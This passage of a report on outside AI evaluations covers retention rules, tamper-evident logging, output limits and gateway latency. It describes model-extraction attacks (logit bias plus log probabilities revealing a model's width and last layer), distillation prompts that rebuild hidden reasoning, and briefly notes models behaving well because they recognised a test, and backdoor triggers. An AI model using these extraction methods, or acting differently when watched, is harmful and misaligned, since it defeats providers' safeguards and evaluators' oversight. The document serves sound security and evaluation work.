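Anthropic's pages aren't quite consistent on the second row. One gives a 30-day retention limit for ordinary API use, while the guide from November says Anthropic doesn't retain conversation content by default. An evaluator that needs a firm answer should get it in the contract.

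Zero data retention depends on the feature as well as the account. At OpenAI, it doesn't cover batches, uploaded files, fine-tuning or the company's own interface for running evaluations, all of which can store data until the customer deletes it. Anthropic also excludes batches, which it keeps for 29 days, but doesn't block customers with zero data retention from using them. An evaluator that switches to batch processing to get around a rate limit can therefore put its whole question set into storage without seeing an error. Fine-tuning, one of the main benefits of AL2 access, can store the evaluator's own examples in the same way.

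Some data is kept even under a zero data retention agreement. OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate results from a prompt on its processors for up to 24 hours so that it can reuse them if the next request begins the same way. It also keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic says it keeps its safety classifiers' results, so a label such as "cyberattack" could remain after the prompt that triggered it is gone.

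OpenAI can also withdraw the protection from a particular customer for a particular model, with written notice, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it.

The models that most need outside testing tend to have the strictest retention rules. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models as having abilities that create elevated risk if misused. They run from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Eligible customers can temporarily use the three Fable models with zero data retention "for their own internal business applications", which may not include safety evaluations.

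Anthropic's API returns an error if a customer without data retention requests Claude Fable 5. An evaluator can use this as a limited check on the account's settings, since a successful request suggests that retention is on or that Anthropic has made an exception. The check can't show whether Anthropic has deleted the text after 30 days.

Buying access through a cloud company adds another possible reader. When Claude Fable 5 came out, InfoQ (2026) reported that Amazon Bedrock customers had to let Amazon share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic for 30 days, with human review, whereas with earlier models everything had stayed inside Amazon's systems. According to Anthropic's later pages, the data stays in the customer's cloud environment on both Bedrock and Google Cloud. But in November, Google still told customers that they must enable sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5 and Mythos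 5. An evaluator can't tell from these documents which company holds its questions.

AWS warns that turning off storage with "store=false" doesn't guarantee zero retention on Bedrock, because with some models, data may still be kept for safety review where the customer can't retrieve it. To get that guarantee, the customer has to set a separate retention mode to "none".

### Who may read the stored text, and two attempts at a compromise

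Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read the conversations it retains for Covered Models. A small group of approved reviewers can gain access, for instance when a classifier flags something, and each access is recorded in a "tamper-proof log" that the reviewers can't suppress or change. Anthropic runs the log, however, and might still be able to change it itself. An evaluator can't test the tamper-proof claim from outside. Google allows authorised employees to assess flagged prompts, but for its own models it exempts customers with a Master Agreement from this review.

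In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. The stored text stays either in infrastructure the customer controls or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across requests and send OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. The customer sees the full alert and can share the text to appeal.

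In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar plan that the company had developed with more than 100 customers. This plan would also keep monitoring data in the customer's cloud, and Anthropic intended to introduce the safeguards in phases from the autumn.

Either system could suit an evaluator well, since the evaluator's questions would stay in its own storage and the provider could still look for misuse. But the model has to process each question in readable form, and an outsider can't see whether the provider's software makes another copy. Hardware that attests to which software is running might help outsiders check this. Alerts could also reveal to the provider which kinds of attack the evaluator was trying.

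### What a court did to a deletion promise

OpenAI's 30-day limit has an exception for legal requirements. On 13 May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright infringement suit against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she refused in her *Order* of 16 May. According to an OpenAI statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the order affected most individual ChatGPT plans and API customers without a zero-data-retention agreement.

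OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September, 136 days after the first order. But the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required the company to keep what it had already set aside. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) said in October that the newspaper was still demanding a set of user data from April to September.

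If an evaluator sent unpublished questions through the ordinary API that June, a copy may have stayed in the preserved data, even though the evaluator could reasonably have expected it to be deleted by August. Zero data retention protected customers better because a court order suspending deletion can't recover text that the provider never stored. A future order could still require a provider to start storing text, and Anthropic's zero-retention terms explicitly allow retention required by law.

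Courts can also order a company to hand over stored logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) described a disputed order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. In March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), Magistrate Judge Ona Wang told OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected texts. Removing identifying details gives ordinary users some protection, but it would do little for evaluators, who need to keep their questions secret.

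### Hash chains

Besides reading the log, someone could change it. A provider that left the cyberattack filter on by mistake might later be tempted to hide the error by changing "on" to "off" in 500 entries.

A hash chain makes such changes visible. The gateway hashes the first entry, joins the result to the second entry and hashes both together, then joins that result to the third, and so on:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

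Here $e_i$ is the $i$th entry and $h_i$ is the hash after it. Each hash depends on every entry up to that point, so changing entry 3 changes $h_3$ and all later hashes. The provider could alter an entry and recompute these hashes, so the chain protects the evaluator only if someone other than the provider already has a copy of the original last hash, which won't match the recomputed one.

Checking one old entry in a chained log takes a lot of data because the checker has to follow the chain to its end. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach gave the example of an 80-million-event log, where the proof for one randomly chosen event could take 800 megabytes. Their tree-based design needed about 3 kilobytes.

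### Merkle trees, with four entries

To build a Merkle tree, the software hashes each entry, then hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, called the root. In a toy version with two-digit "hashes", the combination of two numbers $a$ and $b$ is the last two digits of $3a + 7b$. Suppose the four entries have the hashes 23, 41, 58 and 74, and someone then changes the filter setting in entry 3, so that its hash becomes 19.

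| Step | Original log | Altered log |
|---|---|---|
| Entry hashes | 23, 41, 58, 74 | 23, 41, **19**, 74 |
| Entries 1 and 2 | 3 × 23 + 7 × 41 = 356, so 56 | 56 |
| Entries 3 and 4 | 3 × 58 + 7 × 74 = 692, so 92 | 3 × 19 + 7 × 74 = 575, so **75** |
| Root | 3 × 56 + 7 × 92 = 812, so 12 | 3 × 56 + 7 × 75 = 693, so **93** |

An evaluator that saved the root 12 will notice that the altered log gives 93. It can also check entry 3 without seeing the other entries. It hashes its own copy to get 58, and the provider supplies 74 and 56. The evaluator combines 58 with 74 to get 92, then 56 with 92 to get 12, which matches the saved root. In a log of a million entries, a proof like this needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

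The toy function would be useless in practice, because someone who changed entry 3 could also alter entry 4 so that its hash became 05. Then 3 × 19 + 7 × 5 = 92, and the root would be 12 again. A real tree is secure because nobody knows how to find such a substitute entry when the hash function is SHA-256.

The best-known use of these trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The standard by Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) puts a 0 byte in front of an entry before hashing it and a 1 byte in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

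A log can be tamper-evident even if the provider doesn't keep the text of the questions. If an entry contains only a hash of the question combined with a random number, the provider can delete the question after answering and the tree still works. Crosby and Wallach also described how a log's operator could delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that it had removed nothing else.

### Receipts and published roots

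The evaluator needs evidence that the provider can't later take back. One way to supply it has four steps:

1. With each answer, the gateway sends a receipt containing the session, a sequence number, the time, the provider-side fields such as model version and active filters, and the hash of the log entry. It signs the receipt with the provider's private key, so anyone with the matching public key can verify who issued it.
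2. The evaluator recomputes the hash from its own copy of the request and answer, checks the signature and stores the receipt.
3. At fixed intervals, say every hour, the provider signs the current root of the tree and publishes it where it can't quietly replace it.
4. The evaluator asks for proof that its entries are in the tree, and checks that each new root still includes the old log.

The last check can be short. Suppose the toy log grows from four entries to eight, and the four new ones combine to 30. The new root is 3 × 12 + 7 × 30 = 246, which gives 46. An evaluator that has the old root, 12, needs only the 30 to confirm that the first four entries haven't changed.

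Certificate Transparency uses a similar receipt, in which the log operator signs a promise to add a certificate to the log within a fixed period. If the certificate is missing after that period, the signed promise is evidence against the operator.

A provider that doesn't publish its roots could keep two trees and show one root to the evaluator and another to a regulator. Each tree would pass every check on its own. The evaluator and the regulator can detect this only by comparing roots, which is easy if everyone reads them from the same public place. A provider might object that a tree over all its traffic would reveal how many requests it handles, since a root is normally published with the size of the log. A separate tree for each evaluation would avoid that.

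OpenAI's and Anthropic's retention guides don't mention such receipts, so an evaluator would probably have to negotiate for them. The techniques are old and well understood, and Certificate Transparency has used them on a large scale for years.

### Entries that nobody wrote

A hash chain or Merkle tree reveals changes to entries already in it. But if the provider answers question 217 and never writes an entry, the tree will still be consistent. Sequence numbers don't solve this, since the provider can give the next request the number that question 217 should have had.

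If question 217 is missing from the log, the evaluator can detect the omission by checking its own record, if it has one. To prove the omission to others, it also needs a signed receipt for that question. Without a receipt, a third party cannot rule out that the evaluator invented the exchange. The evaluator's script should therefore stop as soon as an answer arrives without a valid receipt.

This doesn't help with events that involve only the provider. If an employee copies the 500 questions and tries them on the next model, the evaluator gets no receipt and has nothing in its own log to compare. Anthropic's record of reviewer access is similarly limited because it can list only the accesses that go through the controlled path.

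An entry can also be false when it is written. If the gateway writes "cyberattack filter off" while the filter is on, the tree will preserve the mistake. A signed receipt still commits the provider to the statement, which could matter if other evidence turns up later.

Receipts also constrain the evaluator. If the evaluator runs the test ten times and reports only the most alarming run, the provider can show that it issued about 5,000 receipts rather than 500.

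### Reconciling two logs

Before comparing logs, the two sides need to agree on exactly which bytes to hash, because an extra space or a different order of fields changes the hash. The evaluator's script attaches a random identifier to every attempt, and both logs record it. At the end, the two sides exchange the signed roots of their logs before either reveals any entries, so neither can adjust its log to fit the other's. A program then matches entries by identifier and compares their hashes.

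In an invented example, the evaluator's log has 512 attempts, because some of the 500 questions needed a retry. The provider's log has 513.

| Result | Attempts | Possible innocent cause | Possible serious cause | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In both logs, same hashes | 509 | – | Both logs have the same false entry | Evidence from outside the logs |
| In both logs, different hashes | 1 | The connection broke and cut off the answer | Someone changed the text afterwards | The signed receipt, then the text itself |
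| Only in the evaluator's log | 2 | The request never reached the gateway | The provider left out the entry | A receipt, if the evaluator has one |
| Only in the provider's log | 3 | A software library retried without telling the script | Someone else used the evaluator's credential | Network addresses and the library's own records |

The counts add up to 512 on one side (509 + 1 + 2) and 513 on the other (509 + 1 + 3). The totals differ by only one despite six discrepancies, so the two sides have to match individual attempts rather than compare totals.

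A neutral reviewer can do all of this with hashes and metadata. To resolve the one mismatch, the evaluator may have to show the reviewer the text of that question and its answer, but it can keep the rest of the test private.

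## Experiments on output limits and model extraction

By the time an evaluator and a provider compare their logs, the outputs have already left the provider's systems. An output export limit acts earlier by restricting what may leave. Providers mainly want to stop people from copying the model, and researchers have been testing ways to do that for at least ten years.

### What an output limit can hold back

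A provider can remove log probabilities from its responses, or return them only for the few most likely tokens. It can hide the model's raw reasoning and show a summary. It can cap the length of each answer or the total amount an account receives. It can also keep the data on its own machines and let the evaluator run analysis code there, so that only results such as a table of scores leave. Hurel and colleagues call this a no-export environment.

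A cap on total volume restricts some kinds of data far more than others. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so a million tokens come to about 4 MB. Now suppose the evaluator wants the activations for the same text. In a model with 100 layers and a width of 16,384 (the number of values that each layer passes on for each token), with two bytes for each value, they come to

$$10^6 \times 100 \times 16{,}384 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 3.3 \text{ TB},$$

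or about 800,000 times as much as the text. An export cap of 1 GB would let through 250 million tokens of text but the activations for only about 300 tokens. An evaluator could still use all 3.3 TB inside the provider's environment, for instance to train a simple classifier on one layer. The finished classifier would have 16,385 numbers and take up about 33 kB, so exporting it would be easy.

The size of an output is a poor guide to its sensitivity. A size cap that blocks activations still lets raw reasoning through, because it is only text. Companies also often keep the width of a commercial model secret, even though it is a single number.

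Caps on answer length give the least protection, because a user can usually ask the model to continue in the next request. They can also hinder evaluators by cutting off a long task just before it succeeds.

Analysis inside the provider's environment protects the data better, but the provider may be able to read the evaluator's code and learn what the evaluator is looking for. Secure enclaves, which are hardware-isolated areas for shared analysis, could protect both sides. But Charnock and colleagues point out that enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time, and that such privacy tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before companies can rely on them at scale.

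### How the RUSI taskforce rated the risks

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, set up a Google-funded taskforce on access for outside evaluators. It consulted 39 experts, mostly through three online workshops in late 2025. In the resulting May 2026 report, Hurel and colleagues rated how much each type of access contributes to each risk. "High" means the access is a primary mechanism, without which the attack would be much harder. "Medium" means it helps noticeably, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly.

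| Risk | Sending queries | Reading model internals |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High |
| Rebuilding the model from knowledge of how it was made | Low | Medium |
| Safety bypass | High | Medium |
| Use of the model for real-world harm | Medium | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium |
| Access that continues after the agreed period | Medium | Not rated |

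These ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call "merely indicative rather than conclusive" and want to check against data from real evaluations. The high rating for safety bypass follows almost directly from the definition, since bypassing a hosted model's safety training requires sending it queries. An evaluator testing safeguards also has to try to bypass them.

A bigger weakness of the matrix for decisions about output limits is that it puts final answers, log probabilities and raw reasoning into one category, although they differ greatly in what a thief could do with them. A developer can't tell from a "medium" rating which of the three to withhold.

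The taskforce also proposed controls against model theft and safety bypass. To guard against theft, developers would use no-export environments and watermark outputs with a hidden pattern that software can detect later. Developers and evaluators would together limit access to the scope of the evaluation, review session logs, screen staff, and agree on how to store transcripts and when to destroy them. Other proposals include reviewing query patterns and a contractual ban on "distillation-style" data logging. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. To guard against safety bypass, the taskforce suggested time-limited access for attack testing and agreed rules for disclosing the findings.

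Some of these controls could interfere with evaluation. An evaluator that saves 5,000 questions and answers has the same kind of file as someone who plans to train a model on them, so a ban on such logging would have to depend on what the evaluator does with the file. Destroying transcripts also conflicts with later review. If the provider's log contains only hashes, the evaluator may hold the only readable copy. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) considered it unclear whether existing watermarking methods could do what policymakers wanted.

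Hurel and colleagues cite two experiments as evidence that queries can help someone steal a model. The one from 2016 recovered entire models, but very small ones, while the one from 2024 recovered a small part of much larger models.

### Copying whole models in 2016

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked online services on which customers could train small prediction models. Some of these services let customers charge other people for using the models. With each prediction, they returned a precise confidence value. For a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, that value is

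$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}$$

where $x$ is a list of $d$ input numbers, and $w$ and $\beta$ contain the model's $d+1$ secret parameters. Anyone who knows $x$ and $f(x)$ can rearrange this into a linear equation in the secret parameters. With $d+1$ different inputs there are as many equations as unknowns, which is usually enough to work out the whole model.

On Amazon's service, the researchers copied one model with 650 queries in 70 seconds and another with 1,485 queries in about two and a half minutes. On another service, BigML, they copied two decision trees, which need a different method, with 1,150 and 4,013 queries. All four copies matched the originals on every input tested. At BigML's prices, the 4,013-query attack would have cost between 40 cents and \$20. The researchers attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts, and they told the affected services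 in February 2016.

They also tested the obvious defence of returning predictions without confidence values. Copying then took up to 100 times as many queries, but for several kinds of model the copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs. A provider would also have needed a query quota to prevent copying.

### Recovering one layer of a language model in 2024

Large language models have billions of parameters in many non-linear layers, so nobody can solve for all of them in this way. But *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that log probabilities can reveal the width of such a model and even the contents of its last layer.

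In its last step, the model turns a list of $h$ internal numbers into one score for each token in its vocabulary. It does this by multiplying the list by a matrix $W$:

$$z = W\,g(p)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $g(p)$ is the list of $h$ numbers, and $z$ contains the scores. The width $h$ is much smaller than the vocabulary. One version of Meta's LLaMA, for example, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

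So the scores can't all vary freely. For example, a model with a width of two and a vocabulary of three tokens might turn its internal numbers $a$ and $b$ into the scores $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. The third score is then the sum of the other two, whatever the prompt. Someone who saw enough of these scores would notice that two numbers always determine all three, and conclude that the width is two. In the LLaMA model, the 32,000 scores likewise vary in only 4,096 independent ways. Log probabilities reveal nearly the same pattern, because each is a score minus a number that is the same for every token.

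Carlini and colleagues first tried this on six models whose widths were public. Their estimates were off by at most one for five of the models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757 when the official width was 768, and further analysis showed that the model effectively used only 757 dimensions.

Commercial APIs returned log probabilities for only the top few tokens, but they also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a setting known as logit bias. Combining the two features exposed the log probabilities of the other tokens. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers attacked five of its models.

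| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | \$1 | \$4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | \$2 | \$12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | \$2 | \$12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Unpublished, at OpenAI's request | \$200 | \$2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Unpublished, at OpenAI's request | \$800 | \$8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The result matters to competitors because width often correlates with a model's total size, but the attack falls far short of copying a model. In the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, for example, the last layer has about 262 million parameters (8,192 × 32,000), or 0.4% of the total. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers and no immediate practical consequences of knowing the last layer.

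A low quota would have slowed the attack a great deal. Finding the width of each gpt-3.5 model took up to 40 million queries. That many queries would take a week at 4,000 requests a minute, Anthropic's lowest standard limit for Claude Opus 5.5 in December 2026, and about 18 months at 50 a minute, the lowest limit Anthropic offered in May. A cap on answer length would have achieved much less, because the simplest version of the attack needs only one token of output per query.

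After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues proposed defences that included removing logit bias and refusing any request that combines it with log probabilities. Hiding log probabilities while keeping logit bias would work less well, because the best attack without log probabilities still worked, though it needed 3.7 queries per score, about 15 times as many as the best attack with them.

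To measure how often a model picks the right answer, an evaluator needs the log probabilities of a few likely tokens and has little use for logit bias. A provider could therefore offer log probabilities and disable logit bias, which would prevent the extraction attack as Carlini and colleagues ran it. They warn that other settings, such as unrestricted temperature, might leak similar information. Charnock and colleagues cite the attack as a security risk of AL2 access, but the risk looks small with these restrictions, and a competitor would learn far less from the attack than from a large collection of the model's answers.

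### Distillation through thousands of accounts

Distillation copies what a model can do without recovering any of its parameters. It needs only the model's text outputs, so withholding log probabilities doesn't prevent it. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Filtering out dangerous answers doesn't fully solve the problem either. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a model trained on many harmless answers about coding and defensive security may learn skills that also work for cyberattacks, without inheriting the original model's safeguards.

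According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, based on evidence such as network addresses and request metadata. Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model.

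None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. OpenAI made a similar accusation that month, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, as Just Security reported. These are claims by competitors, and Anthropic also used its post to argue for limits on chip exports to China. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much any of the rival models improved.

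If the numbers are roughly right, they are a serious problem for per-account quotas. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account. An evaluator that asks 500 questions ten times each needs 5,000 exchanges, more than seven times as many. A total limit low enough to stop the average fraudulent account would also stop this evaluator long before it finished.

Adding accounts also seems easy. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

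The overall volumes are easier to tell apart, since 16 million exchanges would be enough for 3,200 evaluations of that size. But tests that give the model long tasks can use far more requests. A test with 200 tasks, ten attempts at each and 100 requests per attempt would need 200,000 exchanges, which is more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. Request patterns don't reliably distinguish evaluation from extraction either. Anthropic looks for large volumes in a few subject areas and for highly repetitive prompts, and a safety test can easily have both.

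To limit distillers, a provider therefore has to work out which accounts belong together. Carlini and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they considered quotas on logit bias. Stopping someone with many identities would require pooling the queries of all users, which creates privacy risks.

Evaluators are easier to limit because the provider knows who they are. Under a contract, an evaluator can work from one project with an agreed total, which the provider can raise if the test needs it. Such a cap would do little against a company willing to open thousands of accounts under false names.

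### Defences for the model's reasoning

Someone distilling a model gets more from its reasoning than from its final answers, because the reasoning shows how to reach them. Hiding the raw reasoning is only a partial defence. According to Anthropic, the DeepSeek campaign used prompts that told Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

OpenAI measured how often automated attacks could recover the hidden reasoning from an earlier prompt. It reported that in its internal tests, the attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. The first figure shows that an output limit can be in place and still fail more than half the time. The second is encouraging, although OpenAI ran the tests itself and outside attackers may think of methods that it didn't try.

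In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, these methods restrict how reasoning moves between accounts, use a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it, and penalise persistent offenders with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries.

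The French technology site KultureGeek points out in *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* that no independent auditor has confirmed the claimed 90 to 99% reduction in attacks, and that a fall on Anthropic's platform doesn't show whether the attackers moved to other providers. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it notices, so some of the apparent fall could come from distillers getting better at hiding.

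According to KultureGeek, API accounts created since 31 August can no longer change certain parts of the earlier context with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. This new defence might also restrict evaluators who want to replay a conversation with one step altered.

Anthropic says it mistakenly blocks under 0.1% of legitimate requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. That would be fewer than five in 5,000 ordinary requests. But an evaluator testing whether Claude reveals its reasoning makes real extraction attempts, which the classifier is supposed to block. Without an exemption, the evaluator may have to pay for the blocked requests and could lose its account.

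### What evaluators lose

OpenAI protects its models' reasoning because it can contain information that the final answer leaves out, and evaluators want to read it for the same reason. The reasoning can help them distinguish inability from refusal and see whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluator Apollo Research raised the second concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5. A summary of the reasoning might leave out the one sentence that matters, and repeating the question would only produce more summaries with the same gap.

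An evaluator without log probabilities can often compensate by sending more queries, but rare behaviour requires many of them. If a model chooses a harmful action with probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$, which reaches 95% when $n$ is about $3/p$. For an action the model takes once in 10,000 attempts, the evaluator needs about 30,000 queries.

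With log probabilities, one query could be enough to measure a rare action's probability if a single token decides the action. For a token with a probability of 0.0001, the evaluator would see the natural logarithm, about −9.2. But an API that returns only the top five tokens would often leave out one this unlikely, so the short list that protects a model's width from extraction is less useful for finding rare behaviour.

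| Test | Output that helps most | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model complete a task that software can check? | The final answer | The test is impossible |
| How often does it choose the right option? | Log probabilities | The evaluator needs more queries |
| Does it very rarely choose a harmful action? | Log probabilities for unlikely tokens | The evaluator may need tens of thousands of queries |
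| Is it holding back, or behaving well because it noticed the test? | Raw reasoning | The evaluator has to guess from the model's behaviour |
| Does it have a hidden trigger? | Activations and gradients | The evaluator may never find it |

Even raw reasoning and log probabilities may not be enough to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently when a particular phrase appears. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{25}$ five-token phrases, too many to try under any quota. Activations or gradients can help narrow the search.

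Stephen Casper and others made a broader case against relying on queries in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). According to Hurel and colleagues' summary, they argued that testers can try only a limited number of inputs, that their choice of inputs biases the result, and that explanations based only on inputs and outputs can misidentify the causes of a model's behaviour. Charnock and colleagues largely agree, and cite experiments from 2025 in which attacks that used a model's internal state gave more robust results than queries alone. Casper is one of Charnock's co-authors, so their agreement is not independent.

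The counterargument is that evaluators can already find a lot by querying, at much less risk to the developer. Charnock and colleagues accept that querying can reveal dangerous abilities before release, and suggest that AL1 might be suitable for a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk. Raw reasoning, which they include in AL1, also makes queries more informative, provided that reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

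A developer that withholds outputs weakens reassuring findings most, and those are probably the ones it would most like to publish. If a model writes a working cyberattack in response to an ordinary query, nobody needs its activations to know that it can. But if the evaluator finds nothing, readers have to ask whether more access would have changed the result.

Raw reasoning is the easiest output to share under a cap, among those that an evaluator can't replace with more queries. An evaluation with 500 questions and ten attempts at each would produce 5,000 pieces of reasoning, while distillers aim for "millions of responses", in Anthropic's words. It is unclear how few pieces would help a competitor, so a cautious developer could let evaluators read the reasoning on the developer's systems and take away only their notes and scores. The developer could then see which passages the evaluator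 opened, and a later reviewer would need access to the same systems to check the notes.

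## Measured costs in latency and evaluation time

An evaluator that can't get log probabilities may have to send thousands of extra queries, so the time each one takes matters. Access controls slow an evaluation by checking every request at the gateway, which usually adds milliseconds, and by setting quotas on how many requests an evaluator can send in a day. Researchers and vendors have measured gateway delays many times, but quotas can add far more time to a long evaluation.

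### The time for one request

The time from sending a request to receiving the complete answer is roughly

$$T = t_{\text{identity}} + t_{\text{quota}} + t_{\text{screening}} + t_{\text{first}} + n\,t_{\text{token}} + t_{\text{log}}$$

The first three terms are the times the gateway takes to check the caller, the quota and the question. The next two are the wait for the model's first token, $t_{\text{first}}$, and the time to write $n$ tokens. The last term is any time the answer waits for a log entry.

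Suppose the identity check takes 5 ms, the quota check 2 ms and the screening 100 ms. The first token takes 800 ms, the model writes 500 tokens at 20 ms each, and the gateway writes its log afterwards, so $t_{\text{log}}$ is zero. The model takes 10.8 seconds and the controls add 107 ms, or about 1%.

With 50-token replies, the model takes only 1.8 seconds per call, so the same 107 ms adds about 6%. Over 1,000 sequential calls, the delay adds 107 seconds to the model's half hour. If the script sends 20 requests at a time, the extra wait falls to about 5 seconds.

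Screening accounts for 100 ms of the 107 ms delay, and a gateway can often hide it by sending the question to the model immediately and screening it in parallel. The gateway holds back the first token until the check is complete. Because the model takes 800 ms to produce that token, the caller notices no delay from screening. The provider wastes a little computation on questions it then blocks.

### Logging before or after the answer

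With synchronous logging, the gateway waits for the storage system to confirm the log entry before it finishes sending the answer. With asynchronous logging, it puts the entry in a queue in memory and answers immediately, and a background process writes the entry to storage later. If the server crashes before then, the evaluator has an answer that the log doesn't contain. A gateway that handles 1,000 requests a second and has two seconds of entries in its queue would lose 2,000 entries.

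PayPal has a gateway that connects its staff and software to outside models. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gateway's first design put usage records in a queue in memory. This design silently lost records when the queue was full, retries ran out, a server shut down, or a client disconnected before the end of an answer.

They moved the records to the access log of Envoy, the open-source proxy underneath their gateway, which writes an entry even for rejected and interrupted requests. If the proxy crashes, it can still lose the entries since its last write to disk, which happens every few seconds. If the whole machine fails, it can lose a few seconds of entries that it hasn't yet sent elsewhere.

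Losing a few seconds of billing data is tolerable, but when an evaluator and a provider reconcile their logs, a lost entry looks the same as one the provider left out on purpose. Synchronous logging would prevent most of these losses with little delay. If each write took 5 ms, 1,000 sequential calls would take 5 seconds longer. The gateway could also write a short entry before it passes the query to the model and a full one afterwards, so that the query would still be on record if the system crashed in between.

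Signed receipts also seem to add little latency. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing the responses of language-model APIs, includes a small test on one machine, with 20 runs for each of five scenarios. In the scenarios with the most signatures to check, the gateway's median verification time was about 1 to 1.5 ms.

### Screening the answer

A provider may want to screen the answer as well as the question. If it checks the whole answer before releasing any of it, the evaluator sees nothing until the model has finished writing and the check is done. In the 500-token example, the first word would appear after 10.8 seconds plus the time for the check, instead of after 0.9 seconds. The complete answer would arrive only slightly later. The wait would annoy a person in a chat window but would hardly affect a script that scores finished answers.

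The provider can instead check the answer while the model writes it and stop when something looks harmful, but it may already have sent some of the harmful text by then. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on its first system of this type, reports that during a public contest to break the system, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

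The provider can also review answers after sending them, which adds no delay but can't stop any of them from reaching the user. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI sometimes does this with its Safety Reasoner, a model that assesses content against a policy, to keep latency low.

### Gateway measurements

PayPal's gateway added a median of 4 ms to each request, and no more than 11 ms to 99% of them. Sasidharan and colleagues tested two and four instances of the gateway, each with four virtual processors, at about 1,100 and 2,300 requests a second. A dummy server with a fixed delay of 110 ms replaced the model. PayPal was testing its own system. The test probably understated the delay because all simulated users shared one credential, which the gateway could check from memory, and because timing stopped when the response began, which excluded any processing of the response.

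Vendors report similar numbers. LiteLLM, which makes gateway software, reports a 95th-percentile overhead of 8 ms at 1,170 requests a second, measured on four instances with a mock model. Tetrate's *Envoy AI Gateway Latency* cites a test by the software company Broadcom in which the gateway added about 2 ms, or 0.01%, which implies that the average request took around 20 seconds. Tetrate calls the test independent, but Tetrate sells a product built on that gateway.

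The same few milliseconds can be a large share of a fast request. *Enforcing Application-Layer Policies in eBPF* (2026), which proposes a faster alternative to proxies such as Envoy, measured Envoy in front of an ordinary web application at 1,500 requests a second. Envoy added 3.4 ms, or 47% of the 7.2 ms average response time. An evaluator can therefore infer little about the slowdown they would experience from a percentage reported without the model, answer length and load.

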